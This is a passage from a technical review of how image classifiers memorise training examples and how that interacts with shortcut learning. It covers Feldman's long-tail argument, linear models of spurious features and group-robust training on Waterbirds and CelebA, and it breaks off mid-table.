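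The argument also covers some mislabelled images. If an image is the only one of its subtype and its label is more likely right than wrong, the best policy is to fit the label, even though it may be wrong. Memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm when the training set has many correctly labelled images of the same subtype.

As supporting evidence, Feldman cites training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained network. In one set of experiments, it lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. But private training also adds noise, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

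Feldman and Zhang argue that the networks Arpit and colleagues regularised with dropout had hardly stopped memorising, because the networks still fitted many of the random labels and nearly all of the true ones. On their account, the result does not show that networks can do without memorisation.

### Rare subtypes after a shift

Feldman measures error on the distribution that produced the training data. To see what might change under a shift, we can write the gain from memorising a subtype's only example as

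$$\text{gain} = q \cdot c$$

where $q$ is the subtype's share of the test images and $c$ is the rise in accuracy on that subtype. The theory needs $c$ to be above zero. Feldman calls this condition coupling, meaning that the prediction for one image of a subtype is correlated with the predictions for others.

When only the proportions of subtypes change, his argument can become stronger. If $c$ is 0.5 and the subtype grows from 0.1% of images in training to 10% at test time, the gain rises from 0.05 to 5 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang also warn that methods which limit memorisation will reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups.

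When the test images come from a new hospital or are drawings, $c$ may fall. If the network fitted a photo of a Highland cow by the cow's long hair, that rule may still work in a new place. If it used the arrangement of pebbles behind the cow, $c$ was already close to zero before the shift. Feldman's defence of memorisation and Bayat and colleagues' case against it therefore mostly concern different situations, because Feldman assumes that what a network takes from a rare image helps it with similar images, while Bayat and colleagues assume that it doesn't.

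The minority groups in the standard benchmarks are also larger than the subtypes in the long-tail argument, which justifies memorising images that have no similar examples in the training set. CelebA has 1,387 blond men, and Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land. Members of these groups share core features with one another and with the majority, so a network could fit them by a general rule. Feldman notes that subtypes needn't match human categories, so some blond men may still be alone in their subtype, but it seems unlikely that most are.

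There is little direct evidence on how memorisation affects accuracy under distribution shift. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the long-tail argument to new combinations of rare features, a mild form of distribution shift, and argues that memorisation can help there too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it's unclear how far theoretical results on the long tail apply to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images from ImageNet and retrained, but measured the loss of accuracy only on the ordinary test set. A more direct test would also measure the loss on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-R and compare the two.

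### Do larger networks memorise more?

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes, training 400 networks for each size. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. On ImageNet, it kept rising over the range of sizes tested.

Both results follow from what the average score measures. An image left out of training is in effect a new image, so the average score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, as Feldman points out. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy reached about 100% at 20 layers while test accuracy kept improving, so the gap shrank. On ImageNet, training accuracy hadn't reached its ceiling and was still rising faster than test accuracy, so the gap grew.

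The same reasoning applies within a group. In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA network, training accuracy in the worst group was about 59 points above test accuracy, so the group's average memorisation score must have been about 0.59, assuming that its training and test images come from the same distribution. That supports the second step of the argument, at least for memorisation as the score measures it. With the strong penalty on large weights, the gap was under 3 points, which implies an average score of only about 0.03, yet test accuracy in the worst group was no better. The penalty may also have kept the network from learning core features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, but it suggests that preventing memorisation isn't enough.

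Individual images can differ greatly from the average. Lukasik and colleagues found that as networks grew, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. They say in their abstract that larger networks memorise most images less, but their counts for CIFAR-100 don't quite support this. When they counted only changes of at least 0.05, scores fell steadily for 14.5% of images, rose and then fell for 31.6%, rose for 17.5% and stayed about the same for 24.3%. The images with rising scores were often mislabelled or showed more than one class of object.

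They also trained small networks to reproduce a large network's outputs, a method called distillation. These networks memorised less than networks trained on the labels and had higher test accuracy. Of the images whose memorisation scores fell, 97% were ones that larger networks memorise more. This is compatible with the long-tail argument, because failing to memorise a wrong or ambiguous label does little harm. It is less clear whether distilled networks would still memorise useful exceptions, such as correctly labelled cows on sand, and the study didn't test the networks under shift.

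### Loss curvature as a cheaper measure

Because memorisation scores require hundreds or thousands of training runs, researchers have looked for substitutes that need only one. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used the curvature of the loss around each training image. If a network makes an exception for a single picture, one would expect its loss to change sharply when the pixels change a little. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $v$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, the sum of the squared curvatures is

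$$\text{Tr}(H^2) = \mathbb{E}_v \lVert Hv \rVert^2$$

Garg and colleagues avoided computing $H$ by comparing the slope of the loss at the image $x$ with its slope at a slightly altered image $x + hv$, where $h$ is small. They averaged the result over several patterns $v$ and over all of training.

The curvature values had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75, though the right baseline is probably lower because real scores are less evenly spread. A test with deliberate labelling errors is more convincing. When the group mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, a mislabelled image had a higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. With 10% mislabelled, the figure was 92.9%,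 slightly below the 93.4% achieved by an existing method for finding label errors.

Curvature also identified duplicate images with conflicting labels, which the memorisation scores had missed. These made up 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature. But high curvature doesn't always indicate an exception. In a dataset of clothing pictures, darker items with low contrast also tended to have high curvature.

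Lukasik and colleagues warn that a substitute can correlate well with the memorisation score and still behave differently. They tested two others, one based on the network's confidence throughout training and one on the layer at which its prediction settles. As networks get larger, memorisation scores increasingly split into values near 0 and near 1, but neither substitute showed this pattern. They didn't test curvature, so it's unclear whether it has the same weakness.

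### Where in the network memorisation sits

Where a network memorises matters for choosing between the strong and weak versions of the claim, because the standard test for the weak version keeps the inner layers and retrains only the last one. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze its inner layers and trained new final layers on random 70% subsets. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. They infer that most memorisation happens in the inner layers, which group memorised images with others of their class before the final layer receives them.

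The retraining test can mislead if researchers retrain the last layer on images that the inner layers have already memorised. The minority images may then look easy to classify for reasons that won't apply to new images. Using a balanced set of images that the network has never trained on would avoid this problem.

Evidence is mixed on which inner layers are involved in memorisation. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (Jamroż and Kurdziel, 2022) found that ResNets represent some classes as several compact clusters and others more diffusely. This difference correlated with memorisation scores and appeared only in the deeper half of the network. The paper didn't find it in a convolutional network without shortcut connections between layers. Sablayrolles and colleagues, however, report that even lower layers carry information about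 which images a network trained on.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai et al., 2025) looks for memorisation of minority groups. The study trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then switched off the one to three channels (the feature maps of single filters) with the largest weights or loss gradients. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points in majority groups and by up to 12.0 points in minority groups. Accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable, as one would expect if these channels held memorised details rather than general rules.

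The important channels were spread over several layers, including early ones. You et al. link this to Maini et al. (2023), who reported that memorisation of atypical examples is localised but distributed through the network. The dropout methods in a later section build on that idea.

The accuracies before any channels were switched off, however, fit the argument about memorised exceptions poorly:

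| Group | Training | Test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | 12.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | 12.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 1.4 |

You et al. describe minority groups as having high training accuracy and low test accuracy, but this network misclassified more than half of its training images of landbirds on water. The gaps between training and test accuracy imply average memorisation scores of about 0.12 in the minority groups, far below the 0.59 in CelebA's worst group. Most of the minority groups' test error rate was already present in training, so it can't come from memorised details that failed to carry over to new images.

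The group also trained networks further to reduce their reliance on these channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. The procedure picks the channels using the images with the largest losses, and You and colleagues say it implicitly gives these images more weight. The extra weight could have raised worst-group accuracy even if memorisation had played no part in the original errors.

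## Mathematical models of shortcuts and memorisation

None of the experiments so far kept a shortcut fixed while changing only how much a network could memorise. In a simple mathematical model, researchers can make that change and prove which rule training produces. Most of these models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and have no convolutional layers. The proofs can therefore show how memorisation could make a network keep relying on a shortcut, but not how often this happens in real networks.

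### Cows and camels in numbers

Bayat and colleagues reduce each image to a list of numbers:

$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

The label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background $a$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The core feature $x_y$ varies around $y$, and the spurious feature $x_a$ varies around $a$. The last $d$ numbers, $\epsilon$, are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$. They differ from image to image and stand for details such as the arrangement of pebbles. In training, the background matches the label with probability $\rho$. In testing, it matches half the time, so it gives no information about the label.

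The factor $\gamma$ makes the spurious feature larger, and a linear classifier learns large features faster. Bayat and colleagues used $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 5$ in their simulations. If all the weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the core feature and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the spurious one. The classifier then multiplies the spurious weight by a feature of size 5, so the background's influence on the score initially grows 20 times as fast as the animal's.

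Without noise, the simulated classifier at first relied on the background and got the majority right. It then shifted its weight towards the core feature until it also got new minority images right. With noise, it fitted the training images just as well but kept relying on the background and failed on new minority images. With a second spurious feature added, the classifier trained with noise did no better than guessing on the smallest group.

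Their theorem covers ERM with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ on the weights $w$. The number of training images $n$ grows without limit, $\lambda$ shrinks to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $\rho$ is above 0.501. Under these conditions, the classifier gets every training image right. What it does with new images depends on the noise:

- Without example-specific noise ($\sigma_\epsilon \to 0$), the probability that it predicts the true label $y$ tends to 1.
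- With noise ($\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above some positive value), the probability that it predicts the background $a$ tends to 1, provided that $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m = \rho n$ is the number of majority images.

With noise, the classifier therefore gets every new cow on grass right and every new cow on sand wrong. The condition on $d$ makes the noise of different images nearly orthogonal, so weights tuned to one image's noise hardly affect the score of any other image. The condition on $\gamma$ ensures that the classifier learns the shortcut, which many images share, faster than it learns the noise of any single image.

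### Why the noise changes the result

Training ends where the slope of the penalised loss is zero. Solving for the weights gives

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{t_i - \hat{p}_i}{n\lambda}$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "cow". The final weights are a sum of the training images, each multiplied by its remaining error.

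The proof simplifies the features by fixing $x_y$ at exactly $y$ and $x_a$ at exactly $a$. Let $c$ be what the core feature adds to the score for the correct label, and $u$ what the background adds on majority images. On minority images, the background subtracts $u$ instead. The scores of the training images are then

$$\text{majority: } c + u + s_i \qquad\qquad \text{minority: } c - u + s_i$$

where $s_i \approx |\alpha_i|\,\sigma_\epsilon^2 d$ comes from the image's own noise. A positive score means a correct answer. A new image has noise that the classifier has never seen, so its $s_i$ is close to zero. New majority images score $c + u$ and new minority images score $c - u$, and the classifier gets the latter right only if $c$ is larger than $u$.

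If there is no noise, $s_i$ is zero in training too. The classifier labels the minority training images correctly, so $c - u$ must be positive. New minority images have the same score, so in this case a perfect fit to the training set guarantees the right rule.

Noise removes that guarantee, because a minority training image can have a positive score even when $u$ is larger than $c$, as long as its own noise makes up the difference. A classifier could therefore fit the training set with the wrong rule, but this doesn't show that training would produce such a classifier. To show that, Bayat and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studied almost the same model.

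### What each solution costs

When many linear classifiers fit the training set perfectly, cross-entropy training with a vanishing penalty on the weight norm converges to the max-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest squared weight norm $\lVert w \rVert^2$ among those that give every training example a margin (its score for the correct label) of at least 1. We can therefore compare solutions by their weight norm.

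These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers. Suppose there are 100 training images, 10 of them in the minority. The core feature has size 1, the spurious feature has size 5, and each image has a noise vector of length 10 that is orthogonal to all the others.

- Core feature alone: a weight of 1 gives every image a margin of 1. The cost is 1² = 1.
- Shortcut plus memorisation: a weight of 1/5 on the background gives the 90 majority images a margin of 1 and costs 1/25 = 0.04. The minority images have a margin of −1, so each needs 2 more. A weight vector of length 2/10 along an image's own noise supplies this and costs 4/100 = 0.04. Ten of them cost 0.40, and the total is 0.44.

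The second solution has a lower penalty even though it memorises ten images, because the core feature is small and needs a large weight. With 25 minority images, the second solution's penalty would be 0.04 + 25 × 0.04 = 1.04, slightly higher than the penalty for using the core feature.

The true optimum mixes the two solutions and also uses a little of the majority images' noise:

| Minority images | Core alone | Shortcut plus memorisation | Best mixture | Core part $c$ | Shortcut part $u$ | Score of a new minority image |
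|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| 25 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.27 | +0.16 |

With 10 minority images, the best classifier gives the core feature some weight, but gives the background more. The core feature gets more weight than the background once there are at least 19 minority images, somewhat fewer than expected from comparing the two pure solutions.

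The length of the noise matters as much as the number of exceptions. If the length is 5 instead of 10, memorising an image adds 4/25 = 0.16 to the squared norm of the weights, and the shortcut with ten exceptions has a squared norm of 1.64. The best mixture then has $c$ = 0.59 and $u$ = 0.32, so it classifies new minority images correctly. In this model, memorisation keeps the shortcut in place only when it adds little to the squared norm.

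### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues asked why a trained model would rely on a shortcut when the core feature predicts every label. Their inputs contain a shortcut of size $B$, a core feature equal to the label, and noise. In one simulation, they trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with $B = 10$ and 300 input dimensions. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. By then the training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the classifier had fit the training data closely.

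Their theorem concerns a training set of $n$ examples with $k$ exceptions to the shortcut. There are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that, for large enough $n$, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ if

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Its accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%.

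The condition on $d$ comes from the need to memorise the exceptions without disturbing the other examples. The proof builds weights by summing the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. An exception's own noise raises its margin in proportion to $d$. For any other example, the $k$ noise vectors contribute random amounts that mostly cancel, leaving a typical disturbance proportional to $\sqrt{kd}$. The benefit is therefore larger than the disturbance by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. The condition includes a logarithm because this factor has to be large enough to protect all $n$ examples at once.

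This exposes a gap in the theorem of Bayat and colleagues. They require only that $d$ is much larger than $\log n$, and their proof leaves out the factor $k$ when it applies the earlier result. With a million images, 100,000 of them exceptions, and 1,000 noise dimensions, $\log n$ is about 14 and $d$ is about 70 times larger, but 1,000 dimensions are far too few to fit 100,000 exceptions one by one. They also allow the minority to make up almost half of the data, whereas the earlier result requires less than a tenth. Their conclusion about noise is therefore proved only under the earlier result's stricter conditions. The other half of the theorem, in which there is no noise and the core feature dominates, doesn't depend on this step.

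Puli and colleagues stress that a classifier can come to rely on a shortcut even without overparameterisation, since theirs had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. This doesn't show that it can happen without memorisation, because only about 100 of the examples were exceptions to the shortcut, and 298 dimensions of noise are plenty for memorising those. A classifier needs only enough capacity to memorise the exceptions, not the whole training set.

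They trace the problem to the max-margin preference. A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to examples where the shortcut matches the label. They prove that with fewer dimensions than examples, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use the core feature alone. With more dimensions than examples, this is no longer guaranteed, because the classifier can also use noise to even out the margins.

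To test the idea on real networks, they designed four losses that increase again once a margin passes some threshold. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the 72.8% CelebA baseline had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The gains fit the theory, but they don't show that memorisation caused the original errors, because discouraging large margins changes more than memorisation.

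### Larger networks and noisy core features

In practice, the core feature may itself be unreliable, for example when an animal is half hidden. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, built this into a model to explain a puzzling experiment. They had trained networks of different sizes with a reweighted loss, which gives each group the same total weight however few images it has. Larger networks had lower average error but higher error on the worst group:

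| | Best smaller model: worst-group training error | Best smaller model: worst-group test error | Large models with no training error: worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

The CelebA models were ten-layer ResNets of different widths. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network.

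Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose the core feature varies around the label with a standard deviation of 1, so that it points to the wrong class for about 16% of images. In a training set of 1,000 images, a rule based on the core feature leaves about 160 to memorise. A rule based on a precise shortcut with 50 exceptions leaves 50. If the shortcut had 200 exceptions, the core feature would leave fewer images to memorise.

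They make this exact in a linear model with $N$ noise features whose total squared length is about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. An example counts as memorised when the weights contain a large enough multiple of its own noise vector, which corresponds to the sense of memorisation based on example-specific features. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples and positive constants $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, they prove that

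$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}} \rVert^2 \le b_1 + \frac{b_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \qquad\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{b_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $w_{\text{shortcut}}$ is a separator (a classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1) that ignores the core feature, and $w_{\text{core}}$ is any separator that ignores the shortcut. The norm of $w_{\text{shortcut}}$ grows with the number of exceptions, while the norm of $w_{\text{core}}$ grows with the size of the whole training set. If exceptions are rare enough, $w_{\text{shortcut}}$ has the smaller norm.

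Their theorem shows that the worst-group error is at least two thirds when $N$ is large, and below a quarter in a comparable case with no noise features and a reweighted loss. However, the conditions are extreme, because the minority must have at least 100 examples but make up at most one in 2,001 training examples, which implies a training set of more than 200,000. The smallest groups in CelebA and Waterbirds make up roughly 20 times that share of the training images.

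Simulations showed the same pattern in less extreme data. With 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size, the larger models had lower worst-group error than the small ones.

The theory also explains why reweighting fails in large models. If a linear classifier can fit every example, training converges to the same max-margin solution whatever positive weights the examples have. Removing majority images does change the solution, because the classifier can then use the core feature with a smaller weight norm. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%. But removing majority images also removes the correlation that every explanation of shortcuts depends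 on, so this success is weaker evidence for the role of memorisation than the failure of reweighting is.

One of their results suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation. Without reweighting, the models did badly on the worst group at every size, including sizes too small to fit the training set. Plain ERM can produce a small model that does well on the majority but gets a few exceptions wrong. This cannot happen in the mathematical model of Bayat and colleagues, because its core feature always allows a perfect fit.

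Accepting those errors can even be the right choice for the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss on data like the training data. Some reliance can lower that loss, so a model may follow a shortcut because it is useful rather than because memorisation has hidden the shortcut's failures.

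### Two routes to a shortcut in easy tasks

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, deliberately made the task easy. The core features predict every label and have the same distribution in training and testing. The background takes only two values, doesn't depend on the core features once the label is known, and is a separate input. The simplest version has only four points: cows and camels, each on grass and on sand. The max-margin classifier for these points does not use the background at all, however common cows on grass are. Classifiers trained on images do use the background, so this version must be missing something.

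They found part of the answer in the cost of fitting more images. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the weight norm that a max-margin classifier needed to separate the classes by core features grew with the number of training images. They didn't explain this growth but suspect that larger sets contain more hard images. Fitting only the minority by core features is then much cheaper than fitting everything, and the shortcut can take care of the majority. They call this difference in cost a geometric skew. If $r$ is the norm needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for all the images, and the background has size 1, its weight $w_{sp}$ satisfies

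$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an image's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into a wrong answer. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the margin falls by at most 0.22.

This mechanism resembles memorisation, because the classifier fits a small group using weights that may not work for the rest. But the model doesn't include noise as a separate component, so we can't tell whether those weights encode details of single images or a real rule that applies to only some images. Puli and colleagues raise a similar objection and give an example in which the classifier puts some weight on the spurious feature but still reaches 100% test accuracy.

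The other route, which Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew, does not require memorisation. Early in training, all examples still have similar losses, so the majority dominates the average and gradient descent on the four points puts weight on the background. This weight then takes very long to become unimportant, because the slope of the loss shrinks as the fit improves.

Under the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, the background's weight shrinks slowly relative to the core feature's. If both features have size 1 and the background is right with probability $p$, the background's weight settles near $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for $p$ = 0.9. The core weight keeps growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of training time $t$. At $t$ = 1,000, the core weight is about 6.4, so the background's weight is 17% of it. At $t$ = 1,000,000, the figure is still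 8%. By then the classifier gets cows on sand right, and it would fail only if the sand were much more prominent in testing than in training.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one where the feature didn't match. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifiers fit the data or the norms of their weights, but a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature, so the effect isn't limited to linear classifiers.

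### When fitting everything does harm

In all these models, the classifier fits every training example, which researchers call interpolation. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) asked in *Malign Overfitting* whether interpolation itself is the problem. Earlier work had found that methods for making classifiers behave consistently across environments, or invariantly, often fail when a network can fit all its training data. One likely reason is that a network with no training errors in any environment already looks consistent, whichever rule it uses to classify. Wald and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, no learning algorithm that interpolates with even a small margin can satisfy such invariance properties. They also describe an algorithm that doesn't interpolate and prove that it satisfies them in the same setting.

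This result applies to more than the max-margin classifier, but it doesn't mean that every perfect fit is harmful. In Bayat and colleagues' noise-free case, the classifier fits every training example and still relies on the core feature. Puli and colleagues point out that Wald and colleagues study an overparameterised setting in which the shortcut adds information about the label even when the core feature is known.

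Bayat and colleagues use a small regression task without any shortcut to show that memorisation can be harmless. The input is a core feature $x_y$ plus example-specific noise, and the target is a smooth function $f(x_y)$ plus random errors. Because of these errors, no model can fit the training data by learning $f$ alone. They trained until the loss was below $10^{-6}$, with three levels of input noise:

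| Size of the input noise | What the model learned | Type of memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $f$, with sharp spikes at the training examples | Benign ("good") |
| 0.001 | Only part of $f$; it fitted the rest with the noise | Harmful ("bad") |
| 0 | A jagged function that passes through every erroneous target | Catastrophic ("ugly") |

With the smallest noise, the model memorised the errors through the example-specific inputs, and its predictions for new inputs stayed close to $f$. Noise ten times as large made memorisation faster, because a linear model learns from a feature at a speed proportional to the square of the feature's size. The model then fitted the targets before it had fully learned $f$. Without noise, it could fit the errors only through $x_y$, so it had to distort the function it learned.

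Removing example-specific details therefore fixes the cow and camel classifier, for which a perfect general rule exists, but breaks the regression model, whose targets contain errors that no general rule can fit. A photograph collection with both rare backgrounds and wrong labels would pose both problems.

### Learning a rule and storing its exceptions

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, treat memorisation as part of the task. For example, an English speaker has to know both the rule that gives "jumped" and the exception "went". In their model, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$, its label follows a rule, $\text{sign}(w_\star \cdot x)$, where the weights $w_\star$ are the same for all examples. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is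 set by a coin toss, and they call such a label a fact. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts.

In 1,000 examples with $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, about 200 labels are facts, and about 100 of those contradict the rule. The learner cannot distinguish those 100 from labelling errors. Unlike earlier work on noisy labels, Farné and colleagues measure both the error on new examples labelled by the rule and, separately, the share of facts that the trained model gets wrong. A model that ignores the facts may do well on the first measure but fails on the second.

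The analysis covers linear classifiers, linear classifiers on random nonlinear features, and kernel regression, which predicts from a new input's similarity to each training example. It takes the limit in which the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. With enough spare capacity, a single model can both learn the rule and store the facts.

Learning the rule and memorising the facts can still conflict. All the nonlinear kernels studied can fit every label as the weight penalty approaches zero, but for many of them a larger penalty lowers error on the rule and leaves some facts unmemorised. Only certain kernels reach the lowest possible error on the rule while storing all the facts. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images, the conflict persisted for fixed kernels, but features learned by deeper networks reduced it substantially.

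This is consistent with the result of Bayat and colleagues because the exceptions have a different origin. In the Rules-and-Facts model, the exceptions are to the correct rule, and the learner has no easier wrong rule to adopt. The cow and camel classifier memorises exceptions to a wrong rule, which removes the evidence against that rule.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The table shows the assumptions on which these results mainly depend:

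| Model | Can a general rule fit every training label? | Easier spurious feature? | Noise for memorising? | Rule that the classifier follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues, no noise | Yes | Yes | No | Core feature |
| Bayat and colleagues, with noise; Puli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shortcut, if exceptions are few and cheap to memorise |
| Sagawa and colleagues | No, the core feature is noisy | No, but a less noisy one | Yes | Shortcut, if it leaves fewer examples to memorise |
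| Nagarajan and colleagues, four points | Yes | No | No | Core feature in the end, but very slowly |
| Farné and colleagues | No, some labels are random | No | Yes, with enough capacity | The correct rule, with its exceptions stored |

In these models, memorisation harms accuracy under shift when it lets the classifier keep a wrong rule that it would otherwise have to drop to fit the exceptions. This supports the second and third steps of the argument about lost structure, but only where exceptions are rare and easy to fit individually.

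In the models with noise, memorisation also cannot bring the benefit that the long-tail argument describes, because the noise in each image is independent of the noise in every other. In real photographs, a cow on sand shares details with other cows on sand, and random crops change many of its details each time the network trains on it. The shared details and the crops should both make it harder to memorise images through accidental details than it is in the models.

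### From fixed features to convolutional networks

Most of the theorems describe the end point of very long training, where every example has a margin of at least 1. Many networks, including the Waterbirds network that You and colleagues examined, stop training well before that point.

Training choices that don't affect the end point in theory can also matter a lot in practice. Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight penalty changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points under ordinary ERM. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that larger learning rates made networks more robust to spurious correlations and more reliant on core features across many datasets and architectures. They link the effect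 to training examples that contradict the shortcut and that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A mathematical model that describes only the max-margin solution leaves out these effects.

The most important simplification is that the features exist before training starts. In the cow and camel model, the animal's shape is a single number in the input, and the classifier only has to learn how much weight to give it. A convolutional network has to construct that feature from pixels. It can also change the size of its features as it learns, so the factor $\gamma$ isn't fixed, and the shape feature may become larger and need less weight.

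This limits how much the theorems can help in choosing between the strong and weak versions of the claim. A linear classifier that underweights an available core feature describes the weak version well, but a model that is given the feature in advance can't test the strong one. The accompanying experiments leave the same gap. The Waterbirds models of Sagawa and colleagues used features from a pretrained network. Their CelebA networks learned their own features, but the researchers measured only errors, not what the inner layers contained.

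## Training methods that limit memorisation

If memorising exceptions lets a model keep relying on a shortcut, as it does in the linear models, then stopping a real network from memorising should raise its accuracy on minority groups. Several published training methods are based on this idea or a similar one, and nearly all of them raise worst-group accuracy, some by more than 40 points. These gains don't clearly show that memorisation is the cause, because most of the methods also give minority images more influence on training, which should help whether or not the network memorises anything.

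### Waterbirds and CelebA as tests

Most of the trials use Waterbirds, CelebA or both. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land make up 73% of the training images and waterbirds on land only about 1%. In CelebA, where the spurious feature is the person's sex, blond men make up about 1%. Researchers usually start with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on one of the two datasets. They choose the settings using validation images (1,199 for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA), then report accuracy on the test group where the model is least accurate.

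The results of ordinary training (ERM) vary a lot between papers. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7% in the experiments of You and colleagues, 60.0% in those of Sagawa and colleagues and 72.6% in those of Bayat and colleagues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports 81.2% for its baseline, a version of ERM with equal class weights. Differences in learning rates, stopping times and class weights probably explain most of the spread. A method's gain is therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper.

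### GroupDRO

ERM minimises the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} -\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, the procedure gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss. It needs to know the group of every training image.

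This objective has an obvious weakness in large networks. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the worst group's loss is close to zero too, and reweighting the groups changes little. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with one of two limits on fitting. They either raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual size on Waterbirds (1,000 times on CelebA) or stopped training after a few epochs. They applied the same limits to ERM, with these worst-group test accuracies:

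| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
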